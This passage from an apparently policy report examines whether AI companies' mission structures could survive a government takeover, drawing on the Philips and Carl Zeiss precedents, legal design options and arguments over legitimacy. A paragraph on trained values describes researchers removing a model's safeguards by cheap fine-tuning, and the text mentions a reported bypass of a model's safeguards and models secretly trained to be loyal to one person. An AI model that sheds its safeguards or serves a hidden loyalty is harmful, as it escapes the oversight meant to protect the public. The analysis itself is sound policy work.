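Trustees who are independent enough to resist a government can also resist the company that appointed them. Philips's American trust remained in place for decades, long after the war ended, and the American company became independent enough to reject Philips's own video recorder format and sell a Japanese rival's VHS machines instead.

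### The two Carl Zeiss foundations

The Carl Zeiss Foundation, which the physicist Ernst Abbe established in Jena in 1889, is closer to a mission structure than Philips, which was protecting its owners' business. The foundation owned the optics company Carl Zeiss, and its 1896 statute gave workers pensions and other rights and limited managers' pay to ten times the average worker's wage.

American troops reached Jena in April 1945 but had to hand the city over to the Soviet Union that summer. Before leaving, they took dozens of the company's managers and scientists west, where the group started a new optics works in Oberkochen. Soviet authorities dismantled much of the Jena plant, and in 1948 the state took ownership of what remained. In 1949 a West German state government declared that the foundation's legal seat was now in Heidenheim, near the new works. East Germany kept a foundation with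 the same name in Jena.

For the next two decades the two sides fought in several countries over which was the real Zeiss. The British litigation is the most relevant to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT). A local council in East Germany, acting as the foundation's legal representative, sued the western companies in London in the foundation's name. Britain did not recognize East Germany, but in 1966 the House of Lords let the case continue by treating the East German authorities as subordinate to the Soviet Union. A government that installed its own trustees at the LTBT could likewise have them sue in the trust's name.

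American courts reached the opposite practical result. They refused to apply the East German expropriation to property in the United States and ruled that the western company owned the American trademarks. The two companies divided world markets in 1971 and reunited after Germany did.

Abbe's foundation and many of its rules survived in the West, along with the expertise and, in some countries, the name, but the foundation lost the plant in Jena. It needed a second jurisdiction because the state that took the plant also controlled the local courts and the body that represented the foundation. The foundation had not planned for this. It survived because an army moved its experts and another government gave it a legal home, each for its own reasons.

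### Possible designs for AI companies

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has announced a structure meant to survive a state takeover. The designs in the table adapt devices that companies and legislatures already use for other purposes. The designs and the judgments about them are this report's own analysis, except where an idea is credited to a named person or group. No court has tested any of them in a government takeover of an AI company.

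| Design | Whom it binds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|
| Control rights that lapse or convert on seizure | The company and whoever acquires the shares | Other stockholders or a successor trust, in Delaware |
| Trustees in several countries | The trustees | Courts where the trust has its legal home |
| Licenses that end on a change of control | The company, whoever owns it | The licensor |
| A duty to disclose government orders | The company and its executives | Stockholders, contract partners or regulators |
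| Exit rights for staff | The company as an employer | Each employee |
| State agreements | The company or foundation that signs | An elected attorney general |
| An act of Congress | The president and federal agencies | Federal courts and Congress |

### Control rights that lapse or convert

A certificate of incorporation could cancel a control share's special votes as soon as a government acquires the share. The clause would apply to whoever holds the share, so it could bind a government that took it.

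If special voting rights lapsed on seizure, however, the remaining voters would gain power, and the government might be among them. Suppose Anthropic's Class T and Class F shares both lost their special votes, and Class A stockholders then elected the whole board. If the government had also acquired 30% of the Class A shares, and 60% were voted, including all of its own, it would cast half the votes. A better clause would pass the rights to a successor trust already named in the certificate. The company would have to set up that trust before any dispute began, as Philips did, because a judge might see a last-minute transfer as an attempt to evade the law.

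The clause could also make a seizure cheaper, since government lawyers would argue that votes that disappear on transfer have little value. Congress could get around the clause by declaring it void, or the government could take the successor trust's rights as well. A compulsion order or a Pentagon contract would not trigger it. The clause is therefore most useful against a president who seizes control shares without a new statute and needs to use their votes immediately.

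### Trustees in several countries

Suppose the LTBT had five trustees, with two in the United States and one each in Britain, Japan and Switzerland. The US government could put direct legal pressure on two of them, less than a majority. If the trust also had its legal home abroad, a foreign court would decide who the trustees were.

But Anthropic itself would still be a Delaware company, and an American court would decide who its directors were. The president can also block or unwind a foreign takeover of an American business on national security grounds. Officials would probably consider a foreign-controlled trust's power to elect most of the board a form of foreign control, and could demand changes before the arrangement took effect.

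Export controls further weaken the design. Officials could require Anthropic to get a license before showing technical details to a foreign trustee. During the restrictions of June 2026, foreign trustees could not lawfully have used the two models they were meant to oversee. Secrecy law would also bar them from classified projects.

The Philips and Zeiss cases suggest that foreign trustees matter mainly when they have something abroad to control. An AI company could keep a copy of its weights overseas, with enough staff and computing power to run it. The government could prohibit that as an export, or forbid updates until the copy was obsolete. A second copy would also give thieves another target, a serious drawback for a company whose mission includes keeping dangerous models secure. Philips moved its assets to countries that opposed the occupier, but an American company would need a country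 willing to defy Washington, and its trustees may trust the most likely candidates even less than they trust the US government.

### Licenses that end on a change of control

Companies often sign contracts that end if a competitor buys the other party. An AI company's foundation could own the patents, copyrights and brand, license them to the operating company, and end the license if a government took control. The foundation would then have power that didn't depend on its board seats. Ben & Jerry's directors would have been in a stronger position in 2022 if a charity they controlled had owned the trademarks.

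The licensor could sue anyone who kept using its property, but it probably could not stop the federal government. Section 1498 of Title 28 of the U.S. Code lets the government and its authorized contractors use patents and copyrights without permission, and the owner can claim compensation but cannot get an injunction. Weights are probably better protected as trade secrets, which section 1498 does not cover, but the government could take those too and pay for them. Ending a license also does not delete the copy of a model that officials already have.

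Congress has overridden such clauses before. The 2008 law on Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac lets a conservator enforce most contracts, even those written to end when a conservator is appointed. A government could also avoid triggering the license by controlling the company through a contract instead of buying shares.

Clauses that end an AI company's cloud computing contracts if it is acquired or seized would probably do little to deter the US government. The company needs computers to run its models, but the biggest cloud companies are also American, and a government that could compel the AI company could probably compel them too. Termination clauses would work best against the acquisition of a company whose important suppliers and customers are abroad, since foreign courts might enforce their contracts.

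### A duty to disclose orders

A company could promise its stockholders, customers or trustees that it would tell them about any government order affecting its models, unless the law forbade it. Although the promise would not stop the order, it would give the trustees time to replace directors and give outsiders a chance to sue or complain to Congress. The company should put the promise in a contract with the trust or in its certificate of incorporation, rather than in a blog post, so that someone could enforce it.

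Some internet companies have used a related device called a warrant canary. They regularly state that they have received no secret orders of a particular kind, and stop saying so if they receive one. In 2016, readers noticed that Reddit's annual transparency report no longer included such a statement. American courts have not clearly settled whether the government may force a company to keep publishing a statement that has become false.

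The government can defeat the duty to disclose its orders by classifying an order or attaching a valid secrecy requirement to it. A warrant canary, a regular statement that the company has received no secret orders, reveals only that something has happened when the statement stops, and it works only once. The company would need the government's agreement to tell even trustees with security clearances about a secret order, and the government would have little reason to agree if those trustees were likely to object.

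Disclosure is still useful for the many demands that are not secret. Hegseth's ultimatum to Anthropic became public within days, and the company's customers, rivals and critics in Congress could respond to it. A duty to disclose would make it harder for a chief executive less willing to resist to accept such terms quietly.

### Exit rights for staff

Employment contracts could let staff leave after a state takeover without losing stock they had already earned or having to promise to keep quiet. Before May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing vested stock if they refused to sign a promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the practice after it became public. In June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, an open letter from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, asked AI companies to give up such promises where they concerned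 risks.

Each employee could enforce the right in an ordinary contract suit. But if a takeover gave employees all their unvested stock at once, some would have a strong reason to hope for one. It would be safer for the right to protect only what employees had already earned.

The US Constitution prohibits forced labor, so a government would find it hard to keep unwilling researchers at work, but it could make leaving less attractive. During the Second World War, federal officials stopped many workers in essential industries from changing jobs without clearance. Rules from October 2022 bar Americans from helping with advanced chip production in China without a license, and similar rules could stop AI researchers from using their skills for a foreign rival. Employees who had worked on classified projects would remain bound by secrecy after leaving.

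The Zeiss case shows that a few dozen experts can rebuild a great deal elsewhere, but they had a government's support. AI staff would probably have more effect if, before a takeover, they threatened to leave than if they left afterwards, when the government would have the weights and might need fewer people to run them.

### Values trained into a model

Some of a company's mission might also survive in the model itself. Anthropic has published a constitution for Claude that sets out the values it trains the model to hold, including refusing to help anyone seize power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. A new owner would acquire those values along with the weights, and another developer could train its own model on the published text. Neither route depends on a court, trustee or foreign government. But whoever holds a model's weights can retrain it, and removing a refusal is usually far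 cheaper than building the model was. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues stripped most of the safeguards from OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by training it further on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. Newer models may be more resistant, and a government might not trust a hastily retrained model with important work. At best, trained values would probably delay a determined owner and reveal its intentions to the engineers it asked to remove them.

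### State attorneys general as enforcers

OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware show that a company can give a state official a contractual right to notice that is enforceable in court. Anthropic, which no charity controls, could sign a similar agreement. For example, it could promise California 21 days' notice before transferring control or handing over model weights, and let the state enforce that promise in court. Delaware's legislature could go further and allow the state's attorney general to enforce the balancing duty at every public benefit corporation (PBC).

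The enforcer would be a public official whom the president cannot dismiss, which none of the private designs can offer. But a valid federal order would override the agreement, and secrecy could prevent the notice from arriving. The Trump administration has also shown that it will contest state authority over AI, as when the president ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws.

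States can also agree to weaker terms. *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Fried would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify their 2025 deal should its structure get in the way of a stock-market listing. A company under federal pressure could make the same request, and the states might find it hard to refuse if the company said its survival was at stake.

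### Safeguards enacted by Congress

A statute is the only design in the table that limits the government directly. Congress could forbid any takeover of an AI company without a written order, require a judge's approval within days, and make the government tell a congressional committee about secret orders. It could make each takeover expire after a fixed period unless renewed by Congress. It could give the company's trustees a right to sue and require the government to delete its copy of the model if it lost in court.

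A president who ignored such a law would be in the weakest of Justice Jackson's three categories of presidential power. The company would no longer have to argue about what Congress's silence meant. The defense bill language on supply-chain designations is a modest version of the same idea.

A later Congress could repeal the law, and would be most tempted to do so in the emergency it was written for. A president could also ignore it in secret. In 1978 Congress required the government to get orders from a special court for wiretaps aimed at foreign spies inside the United States. After September 11, 2001, President Bush authorized surveillance without those orders, and telephone companies helped carry it out. The public did not find out until December 2005. Customers sued the companies, but in 2008 Congress gave the companies immunity, and the courts dismissed the cases.

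A statute for AI companies would need to make refusing an irregular order safer than obeying it. It could, for example, deny immunity to any company that obeyed an order without the required judge's signature, and protect any employee who reported such an order to Congress. An executive who received one would then have a personal reason to ask for the signature.

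## Whether a private mission structure should survive a takeover

If one of those designs worked, Anthropic's trustees or the OpenAI Foundation could keep control of a frontier AI company against the wishes of an elected government. Whether they should be able to is a question of legitimacy, or who has the right to make decisions that affect everyone. People who agree on what the law allows can disagree sharply about this.

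### The case against survival

Anthropic's trustees choose their own successors, and voters cannot remove them. Critics might tolerate that in a company selling ordinary software. But they argue that if AI is as dangerous as Anthropic says, decisions about it resemble decisions about war, which democracies leave to officials whom voters can remove.

Publishing a careful statement of values doesn't answer this objection. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes transparency from legitimacy, arguing that Anthropic can publish the values it trains into Claude, but nobody authorized it to choose them. The paper proposes that the public help draft such statements.

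Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction that can't be left to oligarchs. He cites Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10% and still works on AI. He also attacks a draft bill Anthropic supports. By his account, regulators would block a model under the bill only if it could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion of damage. Ackerman calls this permission to kill up to 50 people, which is unfair because the threshold only determines when regulators would block a release. But he is right that outsiders can't see into the labs and have to take the companies' word about the danger.

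Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, offer a more detailed plan. They want the government to turn the companies into public agencies if investors lose faith in them. Product development would work like a national laboratory under congressional oversight, and the data centers would become utilities with local or regional owners. They note that Switzerland, Spain and Singapore already run public AI labs. The two had earlier proposed an alternative to Senator Bernie Sanders’ 50% plan in Schneier on Security's *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026).

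They present this as a return to the companies' original mission, which they say binds them only "theoretically" today. Their condition has not been met, as Anthropic's stock-market listing in November showed. Zico Kolter's testimony about delayed models also suggests the Foundation's oversight is more than theoretical. But the argument about the mission doesn't depend on share prices. If a public agency would develop AI more safely, trustees who care about the mission should want to hand the company over.

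Defenders of the Pentagon made a similar argument about democracy in early 2026. Fortune (2026) quotes Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons maker Anduril, saying that a defense company that applies standards beyond the law in deciding whom to work with wants a "corporatocracy". Stratechery, Ben Thompson's technology newsletter, called Anthropic's concerns legitimate but its position intolerable. Gruber (2026) agreed with Thompson and noted that the journalist Nilay Patel had read the same passage as a case for fascism.

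A post on the blog Birchtree gives the best reply to Luckey. Congress had not defined fully autonomous weapons or set limits on AI surveillance, so the Pentagon's demand rested on executive power rather than a law passed by elected representatives. The president is elected too, but Luckey appealed to what "legislators and elected leaders say", and that argument is much stronger for a statute than for a cabinet secretary's ultimatum.

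Some on the left doubt that state ownership would be democratic. Jacobin's *Don't Just Nationalize AI. Democratize It* (2026) argues that nationalization alone would deepen AI's worst harms under the current administration, and that the people AI affects should decide how it is used. Many of those people live outside the US. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that neither companies nor single countries have a good claim to make decisions for all of humanity, and that a project run by several democracies would have a better one. A US takeover would therefore replace unelected trustees with officials elected only by Americans, which would be an improvement for Americans but a doubtful one for everyone else.

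### The case for survival

Adam Thierer's essay *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (R Street Institute, 2026) warns that every government stake or "partnership" gives officials another way to influence what AI models tell people. His example is Brendan Carr, chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licenses over their coverage of the Iran war and over late-night jokes about the president. Thierer wants many competing models so that no official can control them all.

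This is an argument for private competition, which companies without a mission structure could provide just as well. To defend Anthropic's trust, Thierer would also have to show that an ordinary company would give in to officials more easily. The Pentagon dispute provides little evidence of that, because it was Anthropic's managers who decided to refuse.

Research on AI and the concentration of power describes the more specific danger that nobody may be left to refuse illegal orders if AI systems replace the people who carry them out. Leaders who want to break the law have always needed other people's help, and those people could refuse. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, where several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis. Making the AI reliably obey its user would not help if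 that user were staging a coup.

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) explains why several developers may be safer than one. If the government merged them, no rival would have comparable systems, and fewer outsiders would have the skill to detect a model secretly trained to be loyal to one person. The merged project would also be closer to the White House, since a president has more time for one project than for five. But a single project would reduce racing between Western companies and might be harder to steal from. Forethought's best guess is that merging the developers would be harmful, but it calls this very uncertain. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) also favors several partly independent centers of control that watch one another.

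How well this defends a mission structure depends on which companies the government takes over. If it took over only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google would remain independent, although their regulator would own a competitor. If it took over every frontier developer, a trust that kept even one of them independent would matter a great deal.

A trust would still struggle to monitor how the government uses a model. Forethought points out that contracts often forbid a company from retaining any data from government customers, so the company may never see an abuse.

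### Yielding to lawful orders and resisting unlawful ones

A middle position is that a mission structure should yield to lawful orders and resist unlawful ones. Directors already have to obey valid orders, but this position also limits what the structure's designers should try to achieve. Under it, trustees could sue, speak publicly and replace directors who gave in too easily. They should not hide a copy of the weights abroad to escape any American order, because that would defeat a good law as easily as an illegal seizure. A clause that moved control shares to another trust would be acceptable if it applied only to seizures that Congress had not authorized.

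The rule is clearest when Congress passes a statute. Suppose a law turns Anthropic into a public agency, pays its stockholders and cancels the trust's share. The trustees could lobby against the bill and challenge the law in court, but if they lost they would have to hand over control.

A majority can, however, lawfully create a dangerous power. If the statute put the president in sole command of the models, with no inspectors, Forethought's worst fears could come true legally. But trustees who defied the statute would be claiming the power that critics say they should not have, and later trustees could use that power to defeat a good law. Yielding still seems right, though the trustees should push hard for safeguards while Congress is writing the bill.

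An order can also be secret and legally doubtful. Suppose officials show Anthropic's chief executive a classified presidential order to give an intelligence agency the weights of its best model, and no statute clearly authorizes the order. Under the middle position, the company should resist, but the trustees and most of the directors may not know the order exists. The democratic case for obeying is also weakest here, because voters and perhaps Congress don't know about the order either. The company should ask a judge to review it in a closed hearing, and should not hand over the weights before the judge rules unless it is legally required to.

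The rule works worst when a court upholds an abuse. Suppose a company criticizes the president's AI policy and is soon ordered to supply a model without its usual limits. Emails show that officials wanted to punish the company, but an appeals court upholds the order because the statute makes their motives irrelevant. The company now has to obey. The order is lawful but not legitimate, because the officials silenced a critic with a power that Congress granted for national security. A case like this is easy to imagine, since the two courts that ruled on the Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic disagreed about whether it was retaliation.

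In this case, the trustees should make sure the company complies only as far as the law requires, and they can replace a director who wants to win back the government's favor by offering extra access. The company can also appeal, publish the evidence and ask Congress to change the statute.

### Who decides, and how fast

The company's lawyers are the first to decide whether an order is lawful, often within hours and while their clients face possible prosecution. A trial judge may take days or weeks to rule, and appeals can take months or years. The newsletter *Questioning Power* argues that if a government paralyzed Anthropic for three years, the company could no longer compete in AI, even if it later won in court.

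Nobody has set up a faster process. In the dispute over Fable 5, officials said they had learned of a way around the model's safeguards but gave no details or evidence. The Cairo Review describes cloud providers, AI companies, intelligence agencies and the White House improvising a decision, with no settled way to resolve their disagreement.

Courts are slow, so what happens while they consider the case may matter more than the final judgment. A sensible rule would be to avoid irreversible steps in the meantime. If the government orders a company to withdraw a model it calls dangerous, the company should usually withdraw it first and argue afterwards, because it can restore the model if it wins. If the government wants a copy of the weights, it should usually have to wait for the judgment, because a court may be unable to recover the copy.

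### Safeguards inside a public successor

If trustees should yield to a statute, its terms matter a great deal. Congress could write some of a mission structure's protections into the law governing the agency that replaced it.

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed design. Congress would create a civilian board of technical experts. A supermajority of the board would have to approve starting to train a large model, continuing after the main phase of training, using the model internally, or giving it access to more systems. A special inspector general would audit the project. Any technical employee could briefly pause a training run, but more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Employees could also take a safety dispute to an expert panel through a representative who kept their names secret.

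This would give the project's experts more power over safety than Anthropic's trustees, who cannot halt anything. But the board would judge only whether a model was technically safe, so it could not stop a president from using a safe model against political opponents. Hastings-Woodhouse leaves concentration of power outside the report's scope.

The design also predates Trump v. Slaughter, the June 2026 case about the Federal Trade Commission, whose commissioners served seven-year terms. The Supreme Court held that officials who exercise executive power must be removable at will. A board that controlled a government AI project would almost certainly exercise executive power, so a president could dismiss any member who voted no.

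On the same day, in Trump v. Cook, the Court protected a governor of the Federal Reserve, according to DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026). Justice Barrett, quoted by Talking Points Memo, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings and described the Fed's protection as a special exception based on history and its role in monetary policy. If Congress tried to give an AI board similar protection, the board could not rely on either ground.

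Congress could still make dismissals less useful. Suppose a board has five members, each confirmed by the Senate, and a new training run needs four votes. Two members vote no, and the president dismisses them. The remaining three cannot approve the run until the Senate confirms a replacement. This would work only if the statute also barred temporary appointees from voting. Even then, a friendly Senate could fill the seats quickly.

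Inspectors are also vulnerable to dismissal. In January 2025 President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general without giving Congress the notice the law required. The head of the Government Accountability Office, who works for Congress, is safer because he serves a 15-year term and the president cannot dismiss him. But the Supreme Court held in 1986 that an official whom Congress can remove may not exercise executive power, so he could inspect an AI project and report on it but could not stop it. Forethought proposes giving the office more capacity to audit national security uses of AI, requiring agencies to log how they use AI, and letting whistleblowers in secret programs talk to Congress.

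Dividing control among different owners would not depend on protecting anyone from being fired. Under Schneier and Sanders's plan, a president could replace the head of the national AI laboratory but not the local officials who ran the data centers. A treaty could also give allied governments a say over the largest training runs. But Congress could override the local owners, and the United States could leave the treaty.

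### The objection that a later government can repeal them

All these safeguards depend on the government continuing to accept them. Forethought objects that checks inside a single project would be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", and therefore easier to abandon. A private company that stops serving its customers loses them to a rival, whereas a public project without rivals could drop its inspectors and carry on. By then, it might also be too powerful for anyone to make it bring the inspectors back.

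The objection is serious, but it also applies to private structures. Delaware can change its corporation law, Congress can override a trust, and Anthropic's founders and employees may be able to override one too. It is more useful to compare safeguards by how many people must agree to remove them and whether the public would find out. A president can cancel an internal directive alone, and the Pentagon's rules on autonomous weapons rest only on such a directive. Repealing a statute takes a public vote in both houses of Congress and either the president's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

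Congress could also make the government's control expire unless lawmakers renewed it, so that the project's supporters would have to keep winning votes. The Defense Production Act works this way, and Congress keeps renewing it, so an expiry date alone is a weak limit. It would work better if some frontier developers stayed independent, because Congress could then let the public project end without giving up advanced AI.
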